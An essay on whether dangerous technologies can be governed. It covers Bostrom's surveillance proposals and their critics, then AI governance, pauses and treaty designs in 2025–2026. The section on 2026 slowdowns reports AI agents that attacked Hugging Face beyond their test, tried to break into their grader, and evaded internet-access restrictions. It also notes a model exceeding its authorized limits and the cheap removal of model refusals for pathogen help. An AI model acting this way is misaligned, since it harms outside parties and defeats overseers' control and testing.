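Negotiations take years, and a fast-moving technology can make the rules obsolete before they take effect. But governments sometimes move much faster after a shock. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the United Nations followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, radical plans for controlling nuclear technology were taken seriously from 1944 to 1951.

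A crisis doesn't have to involve a catastrophe. Chesterman also mentions the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which governments signed in 1987, two years after British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. He contrasts it with climate change, where governments have been slow to act even though scientists broadly agree about the danger. A few companies made most of the ozone-damaging chemicals, and substitutes were within reach, whereas almost everybody burns fossil fuels.

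Even frightened rivals need a way to check each other's compliance before they will accept control. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both superpowers, yet a proposed missile freeze failed two years later because they could not agree on inspections. They did sign a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The treaty left out underground tests, for which the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil.

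### Do plans made before a crisis help?

If political openings are brief and unpredictable, having a workable plan ready should help. The ozone agreement is probably the best evidence for this. Governments had signed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, two months before the report from Antarctica. When the report appeared, they already had a forum and an agreed process for negotiating specific limits.

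Plans can also outlast the crisis that produced them. Hatz notes that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the Acheson–Lilienthal proposal for international ownership and applied it to emerging technologies. Old plans can make a radical idea respectable enough to discuss, though that is far short of an agreement.

The INF Treaty shows that the design of inspections can decide whether a deal is possible. It is weaker evidence that designing them early helps, since the Americans developed the narrower inspection proposal while political relations were already improving. The interwar talks are evidence against the value of preparation, because inspectors in Germany had already tested a method that worked and Britain rejected it anyway. The Baruch Plan also failed despite months of expert work.

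These cases suggest that preparation helps when the main obstacle is technical or time is short, but not when one side fears what inspectors would find or wants the weapon regardless. They are only anecdotes, and the sample favours preparation because people remember the plans that governments used and forget the ones they didn't. Nobody seems to have compared crises where plans existed with similar crises where there were none.

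### Low odds and low value

Many of these arguments suggest that an attempt to control a particular technology is unlikely to succeed, but the attempt may still be worth the money. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of killing a billion people, and a treaty would halve that chance. Suppose also that the treaty has a 5 percent chance of being agreed, and that spending $1 billion on research and diplomacy would raise this to 6 percent.

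The treaty will probably still fail. But the $1 billion adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a treaty that would save 50 million lives on average, so it saves an expected 500,000 lives at $2,000 each. If a life is worth $1 million, the spending breaks even by raising the treaty's chances only 0.002 percentage points. If a treaty were 90 percent likely whatever anyone did, spending more on it would be pointless.

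A sceptic therefore has to show that effort makes almost no difference, or that it does harm. The National Institute for Public Policy argues the second, saying that clinging to a failing agreement can damage American security. Such harm could outweigh the benefit. If spending the $1 billion also had a 2 percent chance of raising the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 13 percent, it would cause an expected 600,000 deaths, more than it would prevent.

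Nobody can measure changes this small, so the figures cannot show whether a real campaign is worthwhile. Supporters still need evidence that their work affects what governments do. They also need to compare it with other uses of the money. If better detection of disease outbreaks would save lives at $1,000 each, it should be funded first, even if work on a treaty would also be worth its cost.

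## Would governance strong enough be worse than the danger?

Even a treaty that every government obeyed would not stop a private person who had learned to destroy a city with household materials. Bostrom thinks general protection against black balls would require governments that can watch almost everyone, and some authority that can control those governments. Many of his critics think such a system would itself be a catastrophe.

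### The argument by elimination

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world. The first is to give up technological development. Because he counts scientific ideas and ways of organizing people as technology, this would mean stopping almost all invention everywhere. He thinks this is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up a few dangerous lines of research makes more sense, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has recognized.

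The second way is to change what people want. If any one person could end civilization, the number willing to do so would have to fall to zero. Persuasion has better prospects when only a few states hold the dangerous technology. If the damage comes from millions of people acting for small private gains, more altruism helps only when those gains fall within a narrow range. Suppose half the world's population would do the damaging thing for a gain of 1 percent of their income, and a great moral improvement raises the gain they would require to 2 percent. That saves civilization only if the technology offers a gain between 1 and 2 percent.

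Bostrom also finds gaps in more specific measures. Governments can censor a discovery, but other people may make it again. Restricting materials does not work if they are already widely available. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die, and one laboratory's caution achieves little if careless laboratories come after it.

That leaves preventive policing within states and global governance over them. He defines extremely effective policing as the ability to stop any individual or small group, almost without fail, from doing something that nearly everyone condemns. Strong global governance would make states cooperate even where they have security reasons to refuse.

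| Danger | What policing would do | What global governance would do |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with an easy weapon (Type-1) | Intercept them | Make every state police its own territory |
| States tempted to strike first (Type-2a) | Little, and it might make war worse | Ban the weapon and inspect |
| Many people each doing slight damage (Type-2b) | Usually little, since penalties afterwards are enough | Make every state do its part |
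| Accidents nobody foresees (Type-0) | Almost nothing | Little, unless somebody suspects the danger |

Some dangers would need both policing and global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Policing without global governance could be worse than having neither, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states strong enough to tax and conscript their people.

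### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every cell. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones facing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the ways people could use such a system.

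Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He does not show that the cost will fall that far, but cameras, storage and image recognition keep getting cheaper, and he thinks the money saved by reducing ordinary crime might pay for it.

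Reliability may be a bigger problem than money. If one person in a million tried to use an easily made weapon, there would be about 8,000 attempts worldwide, and a system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would miss about eight. Civilization would probably survive the loss of eight cities, but if a single success could kill billions, the same system would almost certainly fail to prevent that. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 percent, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

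The system would also lead to false accusations. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners. He mentions milder versions, in which only people on a long list of suspects wear tags, or the authorities just keep suspects away from dangerous equipment.

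### Why build it in advance?

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a danger to appear and then act. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, and abolishing nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion, yet after decades of effort they had only partly disarmed. Surveillance would take many years to build, and there might be very little warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction.

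He therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this could enable "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever took power later could simply switch the system on. As a safeguard, he proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic.

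This last argument assumes that the safeguards would hold during the panic. People would be most willing to drop the system's restrictions in the emergency governments built it for, and using it without restrictions would be much easier if it already existed than if it still had to be built.

### Is it a recommendation?

The text mostly supports Bostrom's defenders, who say he only analyses the Panopticon, over the critics who often describe it as his plan. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides, which he considers well known, and he warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that the downsides are minor. He claims only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. The likelier it is that the world is vulnerable in his sense, he says, the more weight this reason carries, more or less in proportion.

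He writes in his list of policy implications that a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world. The critics can cite this passage, but he doesn't say there whether such protection is worth having.

Leaving out the dangers of strong government is still a fault, as Hanson argues in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Scholars have long studied both its benefits and its problems, and he thinks anyone who looks for overlooked benefits should also look for overlooked dangers. The omission matters because Bostrom's argument does not require the global authority to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, for the hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will on everyone else would be sufficient.

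### A tyranny that lasts

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He argued that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could be making this greater threat more likely. In an earlier Econlib post (2005), he explained why totalitarian regimes have been vulnerable when power passes to a new leader. To keep up with freer rivals, such a regime has to expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith in the system. A world government would not have this weakness, because there would be no rivals to keep up with and no outside influences.

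The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from an American libertarian think tank, adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by emigrating. Bostrom accepts much of this. He says that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime need never allow an experiment that could reveal a better way to live. Surveillance might even create a new vulnerability. If automated police could crush any revolt and robots could replace workers, rulers would lose some of their present reasons for keeping their people alive. (He thinks they would usually lose their reasons for killing them as well.)

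*Stable totalitarianism* gives a reason to worry less. A totalitarian regime would have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which would take several unlikely steps. This is reassuring about the world as it is, but less so about Bostrom's proposal, because an effective world government would already have taken the first step. According to *Singleton*, a single government would reduce most of the large risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, but a stable tyranny with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk.

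A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *v* be the chance that a black ball devastates civilization under the present order, *s* the share of that risk that stronger governance would remove, *t* the amount it would add to the chance of a lasting tyranny, and *b* how bad that tyranny would be compared with the devastation. Leaving aside the cost of living under surveillance even when it works as intended, stronger governance is worthwhile if

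*v* × *s* > *t* × *b*

Suppose *v* is 10 percent and *s* is 80 percent, so the left side is 8 percent. If tyranny and devastation are equally bad, governance is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 8 percentage points to the chance of tyranny. But Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation, and civilization could probably recover from that. If a thousand years of tyranny would be three times as bad, the limit falls to about 2.7 points. A world government that doubled Caplan's 5 percent chance of tyranny would add 5 points, which is below the first limit but above the second. All these numbers are guesses, as Caplan says of his own, and other reasonable guesses could give either answer.

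### Who would find the defences?

Defenders of liberal institutions argue that a powerful surveillance state would also make protective discoveries less likely. Most dangers have several possible remedies. Better vaccines or masks could protect people from an engineered virus without anyone watching every laboratory. When many people are free to pursue different ideas, one of them may find a defence that no planner would have chosen. A government that controlled research would have reasons to suppress even harmless inventions, because new industries create new centres of power, as happened when merchants and manufacturers displaced European landowners. It would also want powerful weapons to secure its rule, so it might look for the technologies it was meant to suppress.

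They add that a government with the power to solve a problem may lack the will to do so. Many states could tax pollution but subsidize fossil fuels instead, because the beneficiaries are better organized than the victims. A world government would face the same pressures.

These arguments make a better case against general control of research than for leaving all research alone. Discovering a defence is not enough, because a vaccine may have to reach billions of people, while a weapon may need only one user. Faster research also makes the dangers arrive sooner. Bostrom's supporters sometimes answer that vaccines and masks cannot stop a true black ball, since by definition it devastates civilization by default. That is correct, but we can't tell from a definition how many real dangers are of that kind.

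### Could repression create the attackers?

Ćirković thinks surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Years later she answers a message from another planet and invites its inhabitants to invade Earth.

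Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of potential attackers. If surveillance gradually became totalitarian, it would create more of them, and governments would respond with more surveillance. He recommends limiting totalitarian movements and deradicalizing potential attackers, which he thinks may be easier when their anger began as a moral objection to tyranny.

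The evidence for the size of this effect is thin. He relies on a novel and on general studies of totalitarianism, without data on what turns people into mass killers. Even in the novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire motivated by extreme environmentalism.

We can still ask how large the effect would have to be. If surveillance stops a share *c* of attempts and repression multiplies the number of attempts by *f*, the number that succeed changes by a factor of

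*f*(1 − *c*)

A system that stops half of all attempts does more harm than good if its repression more than doubles the number of attempts. For a system that stops 99 percent, attempts would have to increase more than a hundredfold. The risk that repression provokes more attempts is therefore most worrying while a system is incomplete, as any real system would be for years.

### An emergency with no end

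Security scholars call it "securitization" when leaders present something as a threat to the survival of a thing people value in order to justify measures that normal politics would not allow. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, examine the case where that thing is humanity. They worry that a global security elite could present its own interests as those of humanity, and they point to past violence that people justified in humanity's name. They call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign so far of where this reasoning may lead.

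They also worry about governments treating risks like threats. A threat is direct and close, but a risk may be distant and uncertain, so a government that takes emergency measures against risks can extend them to almost anything. People can demand their liberties back when a war ends, but there could always be an undiscovered black ball, and Bostrom's argument about timing calls for a capacity that is always ready.

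Ćirković says that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures grow with the size of the threat. This is fair, but somebody has to judge how large the threat is, and that person could have a reason to keep the evidence secret if it is an information hazard. Bostrom mentions the argument that a government is dangerously unaccountable if it uses secret information to justify drastic measures. Similar beliefs led the American magazine *The Progressive* to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought secrecy protected the weapons' builders from scrutiny.

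*Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy for existential risk does more harm than good, and argues that such judgements should be made more democratically. Public debate works well for questions that can be discussed openly, such as how long an emergency law should last. It is harder to organize when sharing the evidence would show people how to make a weapon.

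### Controls on a few materials and services

Bostrom arrives at the Panopticon because he asks for a *general* capacity to deal with black balls. Protecting against only the most likely ones would take much less drastic measures, and Bostrom himself suggests starting with partial solutions. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. They could also license amateur genetic engineering, track important equipment, and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. The United States already requires institutions that hold dangerous pathogens to assess the employees who have access to them.

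Such controls cover individuals and small groups who need something scarce. They miss weapons made from common materials, and they do little about rival states or harm that builds up from millions of ordinary actions. Bostrom finds two weaknesses even in biology, where the controls fit best. An attacker can move to a country with looser rules, and the rules still focus on samples of microbes even though knowledge and technology matter more and more.

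But targeted controls intrude on a few professions rather than everyone, and they also weaken the case for going further. In the earlier calculation, stronger governance removed 80 percent of a 10 percent risk, or 8 percentage points. If targeted controls had already halved that risk, the same system would remove only 4 points, which would justify accepting only half as much added danger of tyranny.

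### Surveillance with guarantees

Nielsen calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are other ways out. He also asks whether surveillance could be designed to protect liberty, an idea he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, using mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

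Nielsen's main reason for hope is that governments have hardly tried to keep surveillance agencies in check. Most agencies have had little outside oversight, have seldom divided the work among people with different motives, and have often faced no effective competition. He is also surprised by how little harm companies seem to have done with what they know about people. He says Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen.

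That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple has no police force and its customers can leave. Nielsen, who has not yet offered a design, also says that surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does, which makes competition hard to use as a safeguard.

If someone produced one, it would cover individuals who use common materials, the main gap left by targeted controls. It would miss accidents in approved research, and it would not restrain the states that ran it. It would also miss preparations for an attack that nobody knew was possible. On the magnesium planet, for example, a person making a spark would look harmless, so neither software nor officers would flag it.

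### Several authorities instead of one

Structured transparency divides control of one system among several parties. Institutions can divide power in the same way, with separate bodies that check one another instead of a world government. How well this works depends on how many of the bodies have to agree. Suppose there are five bodies, each with a 10 percent chance of falling under the control of people who would abuse the system and a 5 percent chance of failing to act in a real emergency, and that these chances are independent.

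| Who must agree before anyone acts | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act |
|---|---|---|
| A single authority | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 41% | Almost zero |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five authorities to agree makes both abuse and paralysis less likely than relying on one authority. Letting any one of them act alone makes abuse much more likely, and giving each a veto makes paralysis more likely. The advantage depends on the authorities being independent. Five would be no safer than one if a single political movement controlled them all or if they all gave in to the same panic.

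Separate bodies could also each handle one danger, such as pathogens or nuclear material. The Cato Institute argues that the world can solve its problems without a world government, and the ozone agreement shows that states can manage at least one cumulative harm that way. Such bodies suit slow problems like ozone loss. If their mandates overlap, they can also prevent some accidents by having a second group of experts review risky experiments. They are weaker against a great power that refuses to join or an attack that leaves only hours to respond. They would also miss a new kind of danger outside all their mandates until states agreed on who should deal with it.

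## What does the attempt to govern advanced AI show?

Advanced AI tests both whether dangerous technologies are bound to be discovered and whether the world can govern them in advance. No international body has authority over it, so companies and governments are arguing about who should control it while the companies build it. Some of the people building AI say nobody can stop its development. If they are right, AI may also help people find other dangerous technologies, including recipes for ruin, much sooner than they otherwise would.

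### How AI could speed up discovery

The second point is central to Nielsen's 2025 essay on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task. Nielsen thinks most arguments about its dangers wrongly emphasize whether it would escape human control, because even an obedient superintelligence would give its owners enormous power.

His example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI for a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. Companies train their models to refuse such requests. But a system with enough knowledge of biology to cure diseases also has the knowledge to cause them, and other people can remove the refusals. In an early experiment, the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to retrain an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic agents. Armies, and people who object to any limit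 on knowledge, may not want models to refuse at all.

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Nielsen concludes that work on it may backfire, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development, but does not supply the kinds of safety that markets neglect, such as preventing the spread of dangerous techniques. He is right that obedient AI does not make a dangerous discovery safe. His conclusion about alignment is less convincing, because even strong institutions would be little help if AI systems ignored them. Aligned systems might also recognize a dangerous line of research early or design defences against it.

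MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much faster discovery could become. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. On the trends they cite, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms make that power about three times as effective each year, and improvements after training contribute another factor of about three. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 40-fold a year (they say "more than 30").

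If growth continued at anything like that rate, AI would soon do far more research than people. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people do and its output grew tenfold a year, it would match all human researchers after two years and do ten times as much after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

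More research effort doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries if each one needs a slow or expensive experiment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up fields such as mathematics and computer science the most, and drug development less. AI may therefore bring forward the dangers that people can find on a computer, such as software flaws, before those that need a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny armed drones among the later dangers. They calculate that one insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar.

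### Why institutions would have to come first

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate what such a pace would do to decisions by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. On that timeline, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

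Diplomacy would not speed up by itself. The ban on blinding lasers took nine years from the first warning to adoption, and at ten times the present pace, nine years would bring about 90 years' worth of new technology. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

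In the race described earlier, governance had a 40 percent chance of arriving before the danger. If AI made the danger arrive ten times as fast but governance only twice as fast, that chance would fall to about 12 percent.

People may not be able to concentrate on aligning a superintelligence and leave every other problem until later, even if it could design institutions too. Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them, and treaties and elections take years whatever advice is available. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can wait. There is little point, for example, in searching by hand for drugs that an AI system will soon find in minutes.

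MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of it, and could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make that agreement and would have little reason to keep one it had already made. They suggest that AI systems might enforce such promises, but nobody has built one that rival powers would trust to do so.

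### Who says AI is unstoppable?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that humanity was entering a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November he was asking for laws to slow AI down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build it safely.

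Only the first of these reasons bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it mainly counts against a pause without China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would oppose even that, feasibility is not his real objection. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large enough that fear of China is not a strong objection.

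Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it carries a fixed chance of disaster. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes a rival model, thinks research itself is unlikely to slow but companies could choose not to release what they develop. If he is right, restraint would mean withholding new models, which would protect the public from their misuse but not from accidents inside a laboratory.

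Other people reject the claim of inevitability altogether. In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Eisikovits (2024) points out that AI companies have an interest in spreading this claim because they profit when people adopt the technology. He finds the national security argument the strongest, but objects that it favours an arms race over arms control. He also cites smartphones, which seemed unavoidable until American schools began to ban them. That example shows people can limit the use of an established technology, but not that they could have prevented its invention.

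Karpf, whose work on human cloning predictions was discussed earlier, similarly argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made and regulation changes what is profitable. He notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company might gain from rules that hold back its rivals, so its support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of danger than support from someone with nothing to gain. But the company would also lose revenue if it slowed down itself.

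### The slowdowns of 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they also tried to break into the program that was grading them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might take over much of the internet.

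Several slowdowns followed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first. In August the company also said it would not release a new model without stronger controls on its internal work. Later reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Reuters describe the other slowdowns.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it held back | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks |
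| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of this kind | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Some higher-risk training | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident of new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

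The companies took all of these steps unilaterally, and each decided for itself when to start again. OpenAI's September pause came after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. By then OpenAI had already built the model, so it was holding back from deployment rather than discovery.

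In his September essay, Amodei appealed to the whole industry, adopting the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a July open letter of that name. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he thought, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

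He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised to match it.

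In the two-rate model, delaying the acceleration by two years while work on governance continued would raise the chance that governance comes first from 12 percent to 16 percent, and a five-year delay would raise it to 21 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a short slowdown does not help much unless people also speed up governance work.

#### A pause by the leader

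A company that pauses alone delays the frontier, meaning the most capable AI anyone has, by at most the length of its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks. If it is only two weeks ahead, the same pause delays the frontier by two weeks, though the other four weeks might still make the company's own model safer. A pause that all the leading companies joined would delay the frontier for as long as the pause lasted.

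Anthropic's delay ran from November to January, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the company may extend it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and described his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

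*Страх от загуба на контрол*, published by the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), reports that Anthropic released two new frontier models in November, the same month it first sold shares to the public. OpenAI also continued to release advanced models after September. Both companies said they meant to moderate the pace of their work, not stop it.

#### Is it enough?

Anthropic's other experiment concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had compared Amodei's first appeal to slowing down from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand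 Canyon. After the second appeal, he thought that slowing down to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two he wanted, provided every leading company observes the wait. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

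Outside evaluators were supposed to make it possible to check such promises. Mowshowitz calls the companies' commitment to let them in excellent, but says the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect intellectual property. This is a small version of the conflict between detection and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe in arms control.

### Laws and voluntary promises

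Amodei does not think companies should regulate themselves, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that because laws take time to pass, companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. His November outline for an American law covers only the companies at the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they start to train it, use it internally or release it, and regulators could block any of these steps.

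He would also stop companies from training or releasing models above certain levels of capability until safety had improved to match. Diario TI notes that he proposes no figures for those levels and leaves them to a qualified agency. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. A capability limit is aimed more directly at what makes a model dangerous, but an agency may find it harder to measure capability than to count chips, especially if a model behaves differently during testing.

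Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Alberto Romero (2026) reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

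Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, and Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Under an earlier American arrangement, the government examines frontier models before their release. Chesterman describes that arrangement as voluntary too, and says its testing method is secret.

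The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, and restrict them or withdraw them from the European market. It can also fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

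The Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not reach one that an American laboratory uses only for its own research. Such a model could still help discover something dangerous, or attack outside computers as OpenAI's agents did. Amodei's outline would cover these models in the United States.

### Diplomacy

The United Nations has mostly produced forums and advice. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, its members set up a policy dialogue and an international scientific panel on AI, which met for the first time in July 2026. Chesterman, who worked for the UN advisory body that preceded it, says governments had neither the desire nor the money for anything more ambitious. He points out that in the compact, states commit to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only "call on" companies to respect human rights.

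A scientific panel could still be useful if governments disagree about the danger, as they do with AI, but it can't do much if they agree and each wants to win. Chesterman also thinks people who propose global governance often forget who holds the power. Governments can restrict chips and markets, but a few companies decide what to build and when to release it.

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced further talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, but he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The Soviet Union seems to have seen the Baruch Plan similarly.

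An incident channel is much easier to agree on than a limit, because neither side has to give up anything or admit inspectors. It doesn't slow development, but it might prevent one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack by the other.

### A treaty that counts calculations

Researchers at MIRI, the institute that published the study of Szilard, drafted a much stronger agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts work towards superintelligence until it can proceed safely. People could keep using existing AI.

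The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the European threshold, and would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under supervision. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialized chips, which come from a few factories and use a great deal of electricity. The coalition would therefore track the chips from the factory, gather them in declared data centres and check what their owners do with them. These rules would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, powerful chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022.

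A rough calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. A secret cluster of 1,000 such chips would reach 10²⁴ calculations in about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years, which gives the inspectors time to find them.

The weakness is that the same number of calculations achieves more each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that algorithms have been getting three times as efficient annually. If that continues, after four years a developer will need only about one eighty-first of the computing power for the same performance. Sixteen hidden chips could then do in about three weeks what takes them five years today. To prevent this, the draft treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

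That ban on research is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads or on one laptop, so the coalition would have to rely on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. According to Chesterman, Maas doubts that bans on AI techniques can work in general, because most techniques also have harmless uses or do not clearly correspond to a particular harm. He finds that bans on specific dangerous uses have a better record.

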